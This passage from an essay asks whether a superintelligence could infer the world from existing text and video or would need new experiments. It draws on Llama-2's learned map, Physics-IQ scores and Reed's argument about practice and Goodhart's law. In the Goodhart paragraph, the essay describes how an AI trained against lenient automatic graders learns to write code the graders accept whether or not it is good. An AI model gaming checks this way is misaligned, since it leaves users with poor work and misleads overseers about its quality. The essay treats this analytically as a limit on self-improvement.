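The findings so far support the optimists on one point. Models learned some of the physical world's structure from text and videos that people had made for other reasons, even though nobody had labelled them with coordinates, colour charts or plausibility scores.

The text that taught Llama-2 is full of the conclusions of past measurements and experiments, and anything the model infers from it starts from those conclusions. Books include the distance from Paris to Lyon because surveyors measured it, and textbooks include the fact that heavy and light objects fall alike because people dropped them. Centaur, the model of human choices, relies on psychologists' experiments in the same way. Raw video contains far fewer such conclusions, and models trained on it have produced much weaker results. The sceptics would predict roughly this, but video also takes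 far more computing to learn from, which could explain some of the difference.

Motamed and colleagues also describe the objection that a model that only watches video can't separate causes from coincidences, because it never interferes with anything. A child can push a toy and see what happens. The objection holds for recordings of the weather, but many videos show people interfering with things. A model that watches a thousand clips in which a hand tips over a glass and water spills has seen the results of a thousand interventions. It still can't test a case the clips leave out, such as tipping over a glass with a lid on it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether watching is enough or a system has to act.

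Today's models also need far more text to learn from than people do. Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion words and parts of words, some 20,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a thirteen-year-old has heard. The comparison is a little unfair, because the child also has eyes, hands and a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, it shows that a system could learn from far less data than today's models, and a superintelligence would need even less than the child.

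As with the vintage models, a success is better evidence than a failure of how much can be inferred from existing data. Llama-2 learned its map of the world from text, so the text must have contained the information needed to build it, and a better learner might also be able to locate the buildings of New York from the same text. Low scores on Physics-IQ are therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would need new experiments. To show that it would, sceptics need an argument that applies to any learner, however efficient.

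### Commentary and the task itself

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would not soon become superintelligent at everything. An AI gets good at what it can practise, he writes, and for most tasks the existing record contains only descriptions, advice and commentary, not the steps themselves. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No archive records the moves of successful fundraising, knife fights or negotiations with the Houthis the way GitHub stores computer programs.

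Programming is Reed's main exception, because a program on file is the finished work. He thinks this is one reason AI has improved faster at coding than at other things. In other fields, he argues, more efficient learning won't help, because a learner that needs a thousandth of the data still learns nothing if there is no data. He admits that his claim about what AI companies have on file is partly a guess.

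Commentary has sometimes been enough, though. Llama-2 acquired a map from people's remarks about places, without being trained on the work of surveying. Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease using only papers he had read. GPT-4 forecast the results of unpublished survey experiments well from what people had written about Americans in general. The goal in each case was to know a fact, and people's writing contains evidence of facts. Reed's examples are mostly skills, where success depends on timing or on how someone else responds to what you just did.

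Even for skills, the record may contain more than he allows. One of his examples is Dominion, a card game that Claude can discuss well but doesn't play very well. This shows that reading strategy advice is a poor way to learn Dominion, but the record also includes the rulebook, and a reasoner with the rules can play as many games against itself as it likes. The program AlphaZero learned chess that way, without commentary or human games. Such practice needs no new data when the rules are complete, because it is then a form of calculation.

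Reed argues that an AI practising in simulations couldn't tell whether it was really improving if it had no access to the real task. He points out that, on a well-known set of programming problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that practised against such a grader would learn to write solutions that the grader accepts, whether or not they are good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which gives his essay its title: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The problem is serious where nobody has written down what counts as success, but Dominion's rules define exactly who has won.

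Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, is a better example for his argument. Reed prepares for weeks and finds his plans useless within about five minutes. He could simulate the fleets and planets from the rules, but not the friends he plays against, whose alliances depend on what they want and how they feel about each other.

He makes a similar but, he says, more speculative point about markets, which he connects with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of buyers and sellers reveal what they want only by acting, so before they act, the information doesn't exist anywhere and no simulator could supply it. At an auction with ten collectors, for example, each knows roughly how much she would pay, but some will change their minds when they see who else is bidding. The price will end up near the second-highest limit, but nobody in the room knows that price in advance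 and no archive contains it.

That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to need new observations, but existing data are still relevant. Auction houses publish estimates before each sale, based on the prices of similar paintings, and these are often useful. GPT-4's survey forecasts showed that people's average reactions are partly predictable too. A reasoner with every record of past sales could give good odds on a painting's price, as forecasters do for the weather, without knowing what the price will be.

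Reed's argument is therefore strongest for tasks with live opponents, customers or materials whose behaviour no one has measured. A new product may fail because buyers dislike something about it that no earlier product had. If no existing data correlates with that reaction, someone has to put the product on sale to find out.

### When the model has practised

Evidence from the newest models is harder to interpret because they no longer learn only from records. Developers also train them by trial and error in interactive environments, which Reed describes as a major source of recent progress. In each environment, the model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the results are checked automatically. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Each environment takes one engineer about a week and is meant to correct a single failure seen in a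 leading model, according to Reed's summary of an account by Mechanize, a company that builds them.

A 2026 model that solves a hard problem may be using what it learned from text, from practice with feedback, or from both. Feedback from a program that checks arithmetic or runs code adds no information about the outside world, and a good enough reasoner could have worked out the same result from the rules. But feedback from customers, live websites or laboratory instruments gives the model new data, so we can't tell from its success whether the old records were enough.

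The practice may suggest that the records are insufficient, since companies probably wouldn't pay for a week of an engineer's time per failure if training on more of the records were enough. Reed adds that he has seen no convincing evidence that skills learned this way transfer far beyond the tasks practised. Both observations concern current models, which learn poorly, so they don't show that a superintelligence would need the same help.

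Cleaner evidence comes from models whose training is simpler and better documented, such as Llama-2 with its map, the generators that Kang and colleagues trained from scratch, and the vintage models before conversational training. Developers could produce more of this evidence by testing each new model twice, once after it has trained only on existing records and again after interactive training. Any ability it shows in the first test must have come from the records. An ability that appears only in the second test could still have come from the records, because interactive training may bring out abilities the model already had, like the physics that Esmati and colleagues found inside generators whose videos break the laws of motion.
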